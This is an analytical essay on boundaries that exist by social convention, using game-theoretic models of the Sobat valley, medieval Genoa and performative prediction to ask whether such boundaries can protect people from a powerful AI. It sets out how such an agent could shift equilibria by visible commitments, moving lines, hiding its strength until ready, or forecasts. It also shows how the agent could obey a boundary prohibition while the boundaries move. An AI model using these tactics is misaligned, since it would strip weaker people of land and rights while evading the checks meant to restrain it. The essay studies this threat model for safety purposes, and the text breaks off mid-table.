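# Powerful AI and the boundaries that rest on social equilibria

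## How a boundary can exist by convention

A boundary marks off what belongs to one party, which others may not enter, take or control without consent. Some boundaries follow a physical barrier, such as a river, a cell membrane or a locked door, that stops or slows anyone who tries to get through, whatever they believe. Many others are conventional, such as a property line across an open field, the edge of a court's jurisdiction or a constitutional limit on a president's powers. They have no physical barrier and hold because people expect one another to respect them, and because each person does best by respecting them too. Philosophers and economists study conventions with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Since 2022 a small group of AI safety researchers has also worked on boundaries, hoping to state precisely what a powerful AI must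 leave alone.

### The dry river

In *A Unified Social Ontology*, the philosophers Guala and Hindriks use an invented story to show how a boundary could come to exist by convention. Two herding peoples, named the Nuer and the Dinka in homage to the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard, settle in the valley of the Sobat. The Nuer spread down to the river from the north and the Dinka spread up to it from the south. Driving cattle across would be difficult, so each people grazes its own side. Over the years the climate changes and the river dries up, leaving a strip of sand. The riverbed could no longer stop herders or raiders, but both peoples still treat it as a border and keep their cattle on their own sides.

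Guala and Hindriks want an explanation of this that holds even when every herder acts in his own interest, since habit might explain it only for a season or two. They list each side's payoff from a patch of land, depending on who grazes it. The first number in each cell is the Nuer's payoff and the second is the Dinka's.

| | Dinka graze | Dinka keep off |
|---|---|---|
| Nuer graze | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
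| Nuer keep off | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both graze, they fight, which is the worst result for everyone. If both keep off, nobody gets hurt but the grass goes to waste. Biologists call this game hawk-dove, and economists call it chicken.

A Nash equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no party can gain by changing only its own conduct. If both sides graze, either does better by withdrawing, getting 1 instead of 0. If both keep off, either does better by moving in, getting 2 instead of 1. In the two remaining cells, one side grazes and the other gives way. Both of these are equilibria, because the grazing side would lose by leaving and the other side would lose by starting a fight. Each side wants to avoid a fight and would rather be the one that grazes, but the table shows no difference between them, so the payoffs don't settle who should yield.

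Each side could privately toss its own coin and graze the patch if it lands heads. Half the time exactly one side would graze, a quarter of the time they would fight, and a quarter of the time neither would graze. Each side would average 1, the same as if it never grazed the patch.

Both sides do better if they follow a single coin tossed in public. Guala and Hindriks borrow the economist Herbert Gintis's "choreographer", who tosses the coin and announces either "the Nuer graze" or "the Dinka graze". Everybody hears the announcement, everybody knows that everybody heard it, and so on, which game theorists call common knowledge. A herder who hears the other side's name now expects to find their cattle on the patch, and does best to stay away. Each side gets 2 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 1.5. Robert Aumann first studied such solutions in the 1970s and called them correlated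 equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, everyone conditions their conduct on a shared signal, and nobody gains by ignoring the signal while the rest follow it. Formally, it is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game that adds strategies of the form "if X, then do Y" to the original.

In the valley, the riverbed takes the place of the coin. The Nuer graze a patch if it lies north of the sand and keep off if it lies south, and the Dinka do the reverse. Assume that a contested patch is equally likely to lie on either side. Here is how the Nuer fare under three policies, while the Dinka keep to the rule:

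| Nuer policy | Nuer payoff, patch in the north | Nuer payoff, patch in the south | Nuer average | Dinka average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graze north, keep off south | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Graze everywhere | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Graze nowhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The Nuer lose half a unit whichever way they break the rule, and by symmetry so do the Dinka. The boundary at the sand therefore holds, although the sand itself does nothing to enforce it. A raid's victims lose a full unit and the raiders lose half a unit, but only the raiders' own loss keeps them at home.

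The two sides together get 3 under the border rule, the same total as if one of them grazed the whole valley. The rule prevents fights and wasted grass and splits the proceeds evenly, but the lopsided outcomes, in which one side grazes everywhere, are still equilibria of the larger game. If the Nuer will graze everywhere regardless, a Dinka herder who drives his cattle out gets a fight, so he does better to stay away. How a valley might move from the even split to a lopsided one depends on factors the table leaves out, such as strength and commitment. The table also assumes that herders meet a new opponent each time. If the same parties meet repeatedly, they can build reputations, and the game has even more equilibria.

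The herders could also have used the day of the week or the weather as a signal instead of the riverbed. Thomas Schelling's explanation for such choices, from 1960, was that people converge on whatever stands out, provided each expects the others to notice it too. Such an option is called a focal point. In the Sobat valley, the riverbed stands out because everyone remembers that the herds used to stop there. Guala and Hindriks concede that game theory doesn't explain which signals people adopt, and they leave that question to history, psychology and biology.

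A declaration can serve as the signal in place of a physical feature. In a second version of the story, the two peoples find no river when they arrive. Their elders haggle in the middle of the plain, then call a meeting and declare that the land north of that point is for the Nuer and the land south of it is for the Dinka. If the elders have some authority, or simply make that line the obvious one, herders will follow it. The resulting border is just as good as the one along the riverbed.

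### A rule from inside, an equilibrium from outside

The modern version of this idea comes from David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). David Hume had earlier explained property as a convention that leaves everyone in peaceful possession of what they have, and gave the example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without ever agreeing to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's full definition. A regularity in a recurring situation is a convention when everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to, people have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions, and each prefers general conformity so long as nearly everyone conforms. There must also be another regularity that people would have followed just as readily if the others had, and all of these conditions must be common knowledge. Driving on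 the right fits the definition, because each driver keeps right given that the others do, and driving on the left would have worked as well.

Property fits less well because, as the economist Robert Sugden pointed out, someone who keeps to a property convention does not want others to keep to it in the way a driver wants other drivers to keep right. In the Sobat example, a Nuer herder who respects the border loses nothing if the Dinka leave their own side empty, and if he could count on their doing so, he would graze there too and get 2 instead of 1.5. Each owner would gain if the neighbours claimed less, so a property line, unlike a traffic rule, always has someone on each side who would like it moved. This is one reason why Guala and Hindriks, following Peter Vanderschraaf, build on correlated equilibrium, which requires only that nobody gain by breaking the pattern alone.

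Some social scientists would call the border a rule, and others would call it a pattern of behaviour. Hindriks and Guala, in a companion paper, *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, argue that neither account is enough on its own. A rule is not enough because writing it down protects nobody unless people have reason to follow it. Hindriks and Guala mention a French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers. It was still on the books in 2010, when ten ministers proposed its repeal, but nobody had tried to apply it for a very long time. American speed limits are another example. Where the sign reads 65 miles per hour, many drivers do between 65 and 75 and the police mostly leave them alone, so the limit that drivers follow is around 75.

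Hindriks and Guala argue that an equilibrium alone is not enough for an institution, using the example of a woodland butterfly, *Pararge aegeria*. Males hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor, and when a second male flies in, the two skirmish briefly and the newcomer nearly always leaves. This is a correlated equilibrium, with "who got here first" as the signal. Hindriks and Guala do not want to call it an institution, because evolution has fixed both the signal and the response, and the butterflies cannot do anything else. People represent the rule that connects the signal to the response, so they can state it, think about it, and attach their conduct to some other signal. The theory is called rules-in-equilibrium because it combines the two views. A Nuer herder sees the border as an instruction to graze here and not there, while an anthropologist on a hill sees the same border as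 a regularity that persists because nobody gains by departing from it.

On this account, words like "property" are shorthand. The statements that land north of the sand is Nuer property and that only the Nuer graze Nuer property together add nothing to the original instruction about where to graze. The philosopher John Searle disagrees about how much such words create. This dispute matters more once someone tries to change a border than while everybody respects it.

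In *Understanding Institutions*, a review of Guala's 2016 book of the same name, Risjord objects that the account's main examples (marriage, money and property) are stylised, and that it reduces the "ought" in a rule to the penalty for breaking it. The second objection has some force. Many people would leave a neighbour's field alone even if they could take it without penalty, because they think taking it would be wrong. If so, real borders have a moral support that the payoff table omits. It is hard to say how strong that support is, and it only works on parties that share the moral view, since a herder who doesn't share it stays on his own side only because of the half unit.

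People can change the conventions that set their boundaries by talking to each other, which male *Pararge aegeria* butterflies cannot do with their rule about sunspots. People who have settled on the riverbed as their signal could have chosen a different one, and still can.

### Boundaries as a safety idea

Andrew Critch, whose essays started the discussion of boundaries among AI safety researchers in 2022, wanted a notion of boundary that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, quotes Critch's definition of a boundary as the "approximate causal separation of regions" in physical space or in an abstract space such as cyberspace. Critch's examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a computer network, a lasting separation between social groups, and a national border. Critch warns that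 the word does not "just mean an arbitrary constraint or social norm".

This idea is attractive because, if boundaries belong to the structure of living things, an AI might find them by studying the world, without first learning every local custom. In passages included in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), Critch also proposes treating boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, and believes that the principles for respecting them are simple enough to carry over between species and from small systems to large ones.

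The mathematics uses the Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens a system off from its surroundings. If you know the state of the blanket, the outside gives no further information about the inside. Critch divides a living system into an interior, a passive part of the boundary that takes things in, and an active part through which the system acts. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, a forum post from May 2023, describes two kinds of leak that this division makes measurable. Infiltration is information that passes from the environment into the interior or the active part without going through the passive part. Exfiltration is information that passes from the interior to the environment or the passive part without going through the active part. A boundary is in good order over a period if little information leaks in either direction.

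In the Sobat valley, the cattle to the north and south stay as separate after the river dries up as they were before, so a measurement of leaks would find a boundary in the same place both times. Only the reason no cattle cross has changed, and finding it requires asking what would happen if a herder tried to take them across. Critch's definition can therefore pick out conventional boundaries as readily as physical ones, despite the warning, and a system that relied on observed separation could not tell them apart.

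The same forum post argues that respect for boundaries is itself a coordination norm, and that the line between a personal boundary and a social one is unclear. Its example is a poker player who pretends to match a bet without putting in the full amount. If the others at the table tolerate this, honest players leave for another table, and in the long run the tables where players enforce the norm do better. This brief argument works only if the honest players can leave and the cheat has some need of them. So, as in the riverbed argument, respecting the boundary is in one's interest given what others can do in response.

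The most specific proposal for using boundaries came from David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who directed the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British public research funder. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, from August 2023, davidad assumes that humans would be too weak to count as full parties to a bargain among superintelligent AIs, and concludes that human safety should not depend on bargaining. The proposal was to keep the powerful AI in a sealed environment and let out only plans for limited tasks over a limited time, each with a proof that it meets certain safety criteria. One criterion was that the plan must not violate "the natural boundaries of humans".

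Davidad chose boundaries as a modest alternative to writing down human values, which nobody knows how to do. He thought a short list of things that must not happen might be enough to make humanity's survival likely, and boundary violations seemed like a good way to write that list. According to an explanation of the plan in the 2023 compilation, an AI under this rule could guard people against violence and pandemics but probably could not be set to cure a cancer, which grows inside the patient's own boundary.

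In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a written exchange from early 2024, Chris Lakin suggested that the idea of «boundaries» was meant to cover humans first, then to some degree animals and plants, and maybe nations and institutions. Davidad agreed "to first order", and described the aim as formal prohibitions on harming people, on disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, on shutting them out of cooperation. A reader then pointed out that one could use boundaries to formalise property rights or a community's sovereignty, but that culture, local law and custom set those lines, and they vary wildly from place to place. The same reader allowed that natural boundaries might be enough if the goal is only to keep people alive. That seems a fair defence of the original plan, but it also shows the plan's limit, since people want boundaries to protect more than their survival.

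The proposal dates from 2022 to 2024. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced a shift towards general tools for mathematical assurance, with a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a first demonstration. Davidad left the programme in 2026. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded after he left, he still defends the engineering but thinks the plan's political premise, that the world would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely, no longer holds. The question of what such a check should look for remains relevant.

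### A skin, a bank account and a national border

Skin comes closest to what Critch has in mind, since it keeps bacteria out without anybody's agreement. But in the exchange with Lakin, davidad gives the example of a patient who lets a surgeon cut out a tumour. An AI that guarded only skin would stop the surgeon. The same incision is treatment or assault depending on consent, and law and custom determine what counts as consent (a signature, a parent's word on behalf of a child, an instruction given years earlier). The reader who asked about property raised similar cases. The carbon dioxide one person breathes out enters another person's lungs, and a little alcohol might get into someone's drink. Chemists can measure the dose, but some community has to decide how much counts as a violation.

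A bank balance is an entry in the bank's records with no physical boundary around it. It is worth something only because the bank will honour it and other people will accept the money. Aristotle held that money exists by law, not by nature, and that people can make it useless. Hindriks and Guala mention the squirrel pelts of medieval Finland, which were money for as long as Finns accepted them as money. Passwords and encryption protect the entry but not its value. Someone could ruin the account holder without changing a digit, by getting other people to refuse the currency or the bank to stop recognising the holder's claim.

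Critch's list of boundaries includes national borders as well as cell membranes. When a border follows a river, the water slows people down, but it doesn't determine whose courts have authority on the far bank. That depends on treaties, recognition by other states, and guards who follow orders partly because they expect their colleagues to do the same. Much of what a border gives the people behind it, such as a vote, a passport and a law they can appeal to, has no physical location to fence off.

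AI agents already in use have difficulty with unwritten boundaries. *BARC-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle harmless-looking requests with risky consequences, distinguishes boundaries set by an explicit rule in the agent's working environment, boundaries implicit in that environment, and social boundaries. The agents often ignored the social boundaries and carried out the request. They failed to notice a convention or to give it weight, and better training may well fix this, but an AI that understood the convention perfectly would pose a different problem.

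The border in the Sobat valley protects the Dinka because a Nuer herder who crosses it can expect a fight, and would lose more in the fight than he would gain from the grass. The border depends entirely on these payoffs and expectations, which the calculation treats as fixed because no single herder can change them. A sufficiently powerful agent, whether an AI or a human with an AI's help, might be able to. It could reduce its own losses from a fight, persuade one side that the other has already given up the line, or replace the riverbed with a new signal. Can such a boundary protect anyone from a party that can change the expectations and incentives behind it?

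## What it means to shift an equilibrium

A Nuer herder who drives his cattle across the sand one night violates the border but doesn't change it. The Dinka fight him, and the next morning both peoples still expect everyone to graze on their own side. Fences, locks and police deal mostly with breaches like this, where the rule stays the same and everyone can see that someone has broken it.

An equilibrium shift moves the whole group to a different pattern, which may be just as stable as the old one. A party in the valley could cause a shift by changing the payoffs until respecting the border is no longer worthwhile. It could also leave the payoffs alone and change what the other side expects, or keep the rule and move the line it refers to. Guala and Hindriks do not work through these cases, so the three extensions of their game below are this reference's own. All three start from the same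 payoffs for each patch of land: 2 for grazing it alone, 1 for keeping off it, and 0 each for a fight.

### A stronger raider

An average of 0 makes sense for a fight between equals. Suppose that the winner of a fight gets 2, the loser gets −2, and the Nuer win with probability p. If the Nuer raid a patch that the Dinka are defending, their average payoff is

2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2,

while staying at home pays 1. At p = 0.5 the raid pays 0, as before. At p = 0.7 it pays 0.8, which is still not enough. Raiding and staying at home pay the same at p = 0.75. Above that the border is no longer an equilibrium, because a Nuer herder does better by raiding even if every Dinka herder stands and fights.

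The Dinka will not keep fighting for long, though. A Dinka herder who fights gets 2 − 4p, which is now below −1, and one who leaves gets 1. The only remaining equilibrium gives the Nuer the whole valley. The change is sudden. At p = 0.74 the two sides can still average 1.5 each, but at p = 0.76, with the Nuer only slightly stronger, the Nuer get 2 and the Dinka get 1.

The threshold depends on the stakes. If the winner of a fight gains W and the loser loses L, a raid is worthwhile once p exceeds (1 + L)/(W + L). A people that sends machines to fight instead of its sons might count a defeat as a loss of 0.5 instead of 2, which lowers its threshold to 0.6. If the winner's prize grows from 2 to 4 and a defeat still counts as a loss of 2, the threshold falls to 0.5, so even two equally strong peoples are at the point where raiding becomes worthwhile.

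### A commitment everyone can see

The Nuer can shift the equilibrium even with p still at 0.5, without becoming stronger, if they commit to grazing every patch in the valley in a way that the Dinka can see and believe. They might send out the herds with men who are ordered never to retreat and can't receive new orders. A Dinka herder now expects to find Nuer cattle on his southern patch. He gets 0 if he fights and 1 if he leaves, so he leaves. The Nuer get 2 instead of 1.5. The payoff table hasn't changed, and this lopsided pattern was already one of its equilibria.

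The commitment works only if the Dinka respond to it. If they defend the south regardless, the Nuer average 1, which is less than they had before. The gamble is therefore worth taking if the Dinka are more likely than not to give way. A Dinka herder does better by leaving once he thinks the Nuer are more than 50% likely to come. If he puts that probability at c, staying gives him 2(1 − c) on average, while leaving gives him 1.

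Extra strength helps here too, even below the threshold for open raiding. At p = 0.7, a Dinka herder does better to leave once c passes 1/(4p), or about 0.36. The Nuer gain from committing if the chance that the Dinka will give way is more than one in six. So a side that would lose by raiding can still win by convincing its neighbour that it is strong and won't back down.

The Dinka could also commit to grazing everywhere. If both sides did so, they would fight over every patch and get nothing, so the advantage goes to whichever side commits first and lets the other know. An AI that acts much faster than its neighbours would have that advantage even if they were equally strong. A widely believed forecast that the Nuer will take the south could have the same effect on the Dinka as a commitment by the Nuer.

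### Moving the line

In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) imagines a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. The wall decays into a line of stones, but the line still serves as a boundary because people accept that they are not supposed to cross it. Searle considers this the decisive step that separates human societies from animal ones. The boundary is also easier to move now, since one person could shift the stones in a night.

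Let q be the share of the valley that counts as north. The Nuer get 2 on that share and 1 on the rest, an average of 1 + q, and the Dinka average 2 − q. At q = 0.9 the Nuer get 1.9 and the Dinka get 1.1. The border is as self-enforcing there as at an even split, because a herder who breaks the rule on any patch loses a full unit there, wherever the line runs. The equilibrium therefore gives herders a reason to follow whatever line is current, but it does not keep that line in any particular place.

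Anyone who moves the line needs the others to accept the change. Suppose the Nuer start treating an extra tenth of the valley as theirs. If the Dinka refuse to accept this, the two sides fight over the strip, and the Nuer average 1.4 and the Dinka 1.3. If the Dinka accept it, the Nuer get 1.6 and the Dinka get 1.4. Once the Dinka are sure the Nuer won't give way, they do better to give up the strip, and the same reasoning then applies to the next tenth. In a modern state the signal may be an entry in a land registry, and whoever controls the registry could change it without setting foot on the land.

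Here are the average payoffs in each case, with equal strength unless the table gives another value of p:

| What the Nuer do | What the Dinka do | Nuer average | Dinka average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the border | Keep to the border | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Graze everywhere | Defend the south | 1 | 0.5 |
| Graze everywhere, with p = 0.8 | Defend the south | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| Commit visibly to grazing everywhere | Leave | 2 | 1 |
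| Move the line so that 80% counts as north | Accept the new line | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The Dinka do worst when they resist. When they give way to a commitment or accept a new line, they lose land, but nobody fights and the two sides' combined payoff is still 3. Every herder then follows the prevailing pattern, so an observer who looks only for fights and trespassers will find none. This is a problem for any attempt to protect people by forbidding an AI to cross their boundaries, because the AI could fully obey the prohibition while the boundaries moved.

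### Boundaries that wear out

An equilibrium can also shift without anyone planning it. Suppose the peace that the border provides lets both herds grow, but the Nuer have slightly better grass, so their herd grows faster. Over a century, p rises from 0.5 to 0.74. No herder behaves any differently, but the border is now close to collapse.

Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, call a factor like p a quasi-parameter. People treat it as fixed in the short run, because they don't notice it changing or don't understand what the change means, but the institution alters it in the long run. An institution reinforces itself if these slow changes widen the range of conditions in which people do best by keeping to it, and undermines itself if they narrow that range. The behaviour changes only when the undermining reaches a critical level, so a gradual process usually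 looks like a sudden crisis.

Greif and Laitin give several reasons why people keep to the old pattern in the meantime. Nobody can observe all the relevant conditions, so people rely on the established rule as their best guide to what others will do. People also have limited attention and miss small changes. Those who do notice a change may have no agreed alternative to move to, and no incentive to tell anyone else. The last reason applies quite strongly to a powerful agent, which may know its own strength better than its neighbours do and would gain by keeping quiet until it was ready.

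The main historical example compares medieval Genoa with Venice. The people of Genoa formed a commune around 1096, and its two leading clans kept the peace by mutual deterrence. Each expected the other to seize the city if it got the chance, and each was strong enough to stop it. Peace brought trade, which made control of the city more valuable, much as a larger prize W makes raiding more attractive in the Sobat valley. The clans fortified their quarters, built networks of clients, and taught their members loyalty and revenge.

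From 1154 a threat from the emperor Frederick Barbarossa held Genoa's clans together, and the city grew richer still. In 1164 civil wars in Germany drew the emperor away, and Genoa fell into a long civil war. The city had stayed peaceful without a foreign threat before 1154, but now the absence of one was enough to break the peace, because there was more to fight over and the clans had armed.

In 1194 the Genoese hired an outsider, the podestà, to govern for a year with his own soldiers and side against any clan that tried to take over. The clans could believe this threat because he collected his high wage at the end of his term, and a clan that had seized the city would have had no reason to pay him. This worked for a while, but it only balanced the clans against each other, and they kept arming until the system collapsed.

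Venice's clans also fought for control at first. From the eleventh century they built institutions around the expectation that the others would unite against any clan that tried to seize power. The rules limited the power of the doge, the city's elected head, and gave every important clan a share of the gains from political cooperation. A nominating committee chose the doge through alternating rounds of delegation and drawing lots, which made the office hard for any clan to capture. Clans had little reason to arm, so they became less able to fight each other and the arrangement grew more secure.

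Greif and Laitin also describe a boundary between groups that reinforces itself. Nigeria became independent in 1960 with three regions, each dominated by one large ethnic group. The federal government later shared oil revenue among the states, so a group that could show it was distinct from its neighbours had a reason to demand its own state, and the boundaries between groups became more important to people on both sides. By 1996 there were 36 states, and a single group dominated almost every one.

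Two Italian cities and a federation illustrate the theory more than they test it, and Greif and Laitin don't claim to explain why Genoa and Venice began with different institutions. Still, the comparison suggests what to look for in a boundary. Venice's rules meant that each clan faced the combined strength of the others, and over time they also reduced what any clan could gain by arming. They would have done little to stop a clan stronger than all the rest combined.

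Some boundaries may weaken before anyone is strong enough to overturn them. Greif and Laitin note that if people know when an institution will end, far fewer patterns of behaviour can sustain themselves in the meantime. This applies where people cooperate now to secure cooperation later, as the Genoese clans did, but not in the simple Sobat game, where herders meet a new opponent each time. If everybody expected an AI to be able to take whatever it liked by a certain date, arrangements that depend on future dealings could start to fail well before then.

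### The argument in steps

The Sobat calculations support a general argument about conventional boundaries and powerful agents:

1. A conventional boundary consists in an equilibrium.
2. Payoffs, expectations and signals determine which patterns are equilibria and which of them a group follows.
3. A powerful agent can change at least one of these.
4. It sometimes gains by doing so.
5. In those cases, therefore, the boundary does not protect the weaker party from it.

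The conclusion is compatible with a powerful agent taking nothing. The agent might be kind or uninterested, or it might earn more by trading with its neighbours than by taking their land. In each case, the weaker party is safe for a reason other than the convention.

Step 2 is ordinary game theory. Step 3 is an empirical claim whose truth will vary from one boundary to another. Winning fights, making believable commitments and controlling records are different abilities, and an agent could have one without the others. But any one of them is enough, so the weaker party has to worry about all three. Step 4 includes the word "sometimes" because shifting an equilibrium involves losses, which the Sobat table leaves out. The Nuer gain only half a unit by committing to graze everywhere, so if they lost more than that in making the commitment believable, they would do better to leave the border alone.

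### Was the border ever an equilibrium?

A game theorist could object that the argument misuses the word "equilibrium". The powerful agent is one of the players, so if it can gain by making a commitment or moving the stones, the border was never an equilibrium of the real game, which includes those moves.

This is correct as a point about definitions, and the Sobat game can be rewritten to respect it. In the new version, before the herders go out, the Nuer choose whether to commit publicly to grazing everywhere, which reduces their payoff by k. If they commit, the Dinka leave, because leaving gives them 1 and staying gives them 0, and the Nuer get 2 − k. If they don't, both sides keep to the border and the Nuer get 1.5. The Nuer therefore commit whenever k is less than half a unit. When k is larger, the border is an equilibrium of the expanded game too, and the objector is right that it protects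 the Dinka.

When k is small, the Dinka might try to save the border by vowing to fight for the south whatever the Nuer do. If the Nuer believed this, they would expect to average 1 − k after committing, so they would stay at home. That is also a Nash equilibrium of the bigger game, but it depends on a threat the Dinka would not want to carry out, since fighting would get them 0 and giving up the south would get them 1. Greif and Laitin use a stricter test, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires every threat and promise to be credible. The vow fails this test unless giving up land is painful in itself. If a herder would feel shame worth more than one unit at giving up the land, he really would fight, and the Nuer would know it.

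A sense of honour can therefore protect a boundary, within limits. At p = 0.7, the shame would have to be worth more than 1.8 units to make a Dinka herder stand his ground, and if p were above 0.75, the Nuer would raid even if he stood his ground. Honour can also do harm. Genoa's clans taught their members to take revenge, and Greif and Laitin count this among the developments that helped to wreck the city's peace.

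The objection is most useful as a reason to be precise. Calling a boundary an equilibrium is a claim about particular players and the moves open to them. The Sobat border arose between two peoples of equal strength who could either graze a patch or keep off it. When a party arrives that can do much more, the old calculation no longer shows whether the border will hold, and someone has to redo it with the new moves included. Existing property lines and jurisdictions developed among humans, so their long history is weak evidence of how they would hold up against an AI with a very different set of moves. Even a border that passes this check is safe only against parties acting alone, because a Nash equilibrium does not rule out that several parties could gain by departing from it together.

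### A right can outlast its violation

A more radical objection is that boundaries aren't equilibria at all. Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, replies to Hindriks and Guala that an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for an institution. He argues that institutions consist of status functions, which a person or object can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status, as they do with money. These statuses carry rights and duties, which give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. If the south is Dinka property, a Nuer herder has a reason to stay out even when he would profit by going in.

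Searle contrasts driving with promising. Leaving the law aside, the only reason to drive on the right is that everyone else does. A promise binds the person who made it even if other people break theirs, and Searle allows that most people may break most of their promises most of the time. He also asks what happens to the Nuer and the Dinka once respecting the border no longer benefits them both. He answers that someone who recognises a property right already has a reason to respect it, whether or not there is an equilibrium.

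Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, reaches a similar view from the theory of definition. He argues that an institution is a system of rules, and that the behaviour the rules usually produce should not be part of its definition. A bird on a branch is still a bird although it isn't flying, and a firm still exists when its workers are on holiday. But Hodgson also requires the rules to be in actual or potential use and to act as a real constraint. A border that everyone had permanently stopped respecting would fail that condition.

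Guala and Hindriks include duties in their theory by subtracting an amount, delta, from the payoff for breaking a norm. Delta can reflect a person's own conscience or what other people do to offenders, and Guala and Hindriks deliberately don't choose between the two. In the Sobat valley a raid would then pay 4p − 2 − delta, and the border would hold until p passed (3 + delta)/4. With a delta of 1 the threshold is 1, so even a side certain to win every fight would gain nothing by raiding. A fairly modest norm can therefore restrain a very strong neighbour, provided that breaking it really does lower the neighbour's payoff.

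Searle would say that this misses the point, because a duty is a reason and not a penalty. He may well be right about what property is. People distinguish between "I would lose by taking it" and "it isn't mine", and the original payoff table doesn't represent that difference. But the weaker party needs to know whether its right will keep anyone out, and a right can exist without doing so. The south can still be Dinka land if the Nuer overrun it, just as a stolen bicycle still belongs to its owner.

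Searle writes that white settlers simply stole land from Native Americans, and he asks sarcastically whether that was supposed to be a Nash equilibrium. The word "stole" implies that the land belonged to its inhabitants, but their right to it did not keep the settlers out. In *Social Ontology* Searle says that without other people's recognition "your power is not worth a damn". The article also borrows a less violent case from the economist Hernando de Soto. In countries such as Egypt, many people have no deed to land that their neighbours recognise as theirs. Because their right is effective only among the people who recognise it, they can live on the land but can't use it as security for a bank loan.

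A powerful agent might also be able to end a right altogether. Searle holds that institutions continue to exist through the same kind of declaration that created them, so a right that rests on collective acceptance would disappear if an agent persuaded everyone to stop accepting it. *Restructuring Searle’s Making the Social World* objects that not all rights depend on acceptance, since people have human rights even where nobody recognises them. If so, some rights would survive any equilibrium shift, but having those rights would not be enough to keep people safe.

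A right that outlasts its violation is still worth having because it gives the Dinka grounds for demanding their land back, gives outsiders a reason to help them, and preserves a line to return to if the balance of strength changes. But all three depend on what other people do, which the powerful agent may also be able to change. The exception is an agent that respects the right because it accepts the reason behind it. Searle concedes that plenty of people recognise their obligations and are unmoved by them. A strong neighbour that was unmoved in this way and could also escape punishment would have a delta of zero, and the border would again fail at 0.75.

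## When predicting or describing a boundary changes it

If enough Dinka herders believe a forecast that the Nuer will take the south, they leave, the Nuer move in, and the forecast comes true. This effect is called performativity: a forecast, model or rule changes the behaviour it describes because people hear it and act on it. An AI could shift a boundary this way without breaking any rule and without anyone planning it.

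### From option prices to machine learning

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) made the idea well known by showing how financial models can change the markets they describe. An option is the right to buy or sell a share later at a price fixed now. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for pricing options, and an options exchange opened in Chicago. Prices there fitted the formula poorly at first. Traders then began using price sheets calculated from the formula to spot options that looked overpriced or underpriced, and their trading moved prices closer to it. The fit worsened again after the stock market crash of October 1987.

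Economists had worried about this for much longer. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, begins with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did and so make itself wrong. A private forecast avoids this problem, and in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without jumps. Suppose the forecast and the outcome are both shares between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low, so some forecast in that range must equal the outcome it produces.

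The theorem shows that at least one accurate forecast exists, but not how many there are or whether anyone would want them to come true.

### Stable and optimal models

Until recently, most machine learning researchers assumed that the data stay the same whichever model an operator deploys. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the default more likely. Acting on the prediction has this effect even if the bank never publishes it.

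Write θ for a model, D(θ) for the data that people generate once the model is in use, and Risk(θ, D) for the model's average error on data D. There are now two senses in which a model can be the best one:

- A model θ* is performatively stable if no other θ has a lower Risk(θ, D(θ*)).
- A model θ* is performatively optimal if no other θ has a lower Risk(θ, D(θ)).

To test for stability, the operator checks whether any rival would better fit the data that the current model produced, while to test for optimality, the operator evaluates each rival on the data it would itself produce.

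Companies often retrain a model on fresh data, deploy the new version, and retrain again. If this process settles, the result is a stable model, because retraining then returns the model already in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber. Nothing in the data contradicts it, though another model might do better if deployed. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together when a model has little influence and the measure of error is well behaved. Otherwise, stable models can be far from optimal, so in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic looked for ways to find optimal models directly.

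An operator can reduce a model's error by learning, which means fitting the model to people as they are, or by steering, which means changing people until they are easier to predict.

### Two forecasts for the valley

Suppose that each spring an AI publishes a forecast of the share of herders who will respect the border. A low forecast drives Dinka herders out of the south and tempts Nuer herders to move in, so the actual share depends partly on the forecast. The two examples below use invented numbers.

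In the first, the share of people who respect the line is 0.3 + 0.5f, where f is the forecast. This would happen if 30% of herders respected the line whatever the forecast, 20% never did, and each of the rest did so only if the forecast was above a personal threshold, with the thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. The forecast is accurate only if f = 0.3 + 0.5f, which gives f = 0.6.

An AI that starts with a bad forecast and retrains every year will converge on 0.6. If it forecasts 0.2, the true share is 0.4. If it forecasts 0.4 the next year, the share is 0.5, and the year after that it is 0.55. The gap to 0.6 halves each year. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. For squared error, retraining converges on a single stable model provided the outcome moves by less than the forecast does, and here it moves by half as much.

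Whether 0.6 is also optimal depends on how the operator scores the AI. If the score is the gap between the forecast and the total share, 0.6 is optimal, since the gap is zero. But operators usually score machine learning systems case by case. Count each herder as 1 if he respects the line and 0 if he doesn't, and take the average squared difference between that number and the forecast:

| Forecast | Share who respect the line | Gap in the total | Average squared error per herder |
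|---|---|---|---|
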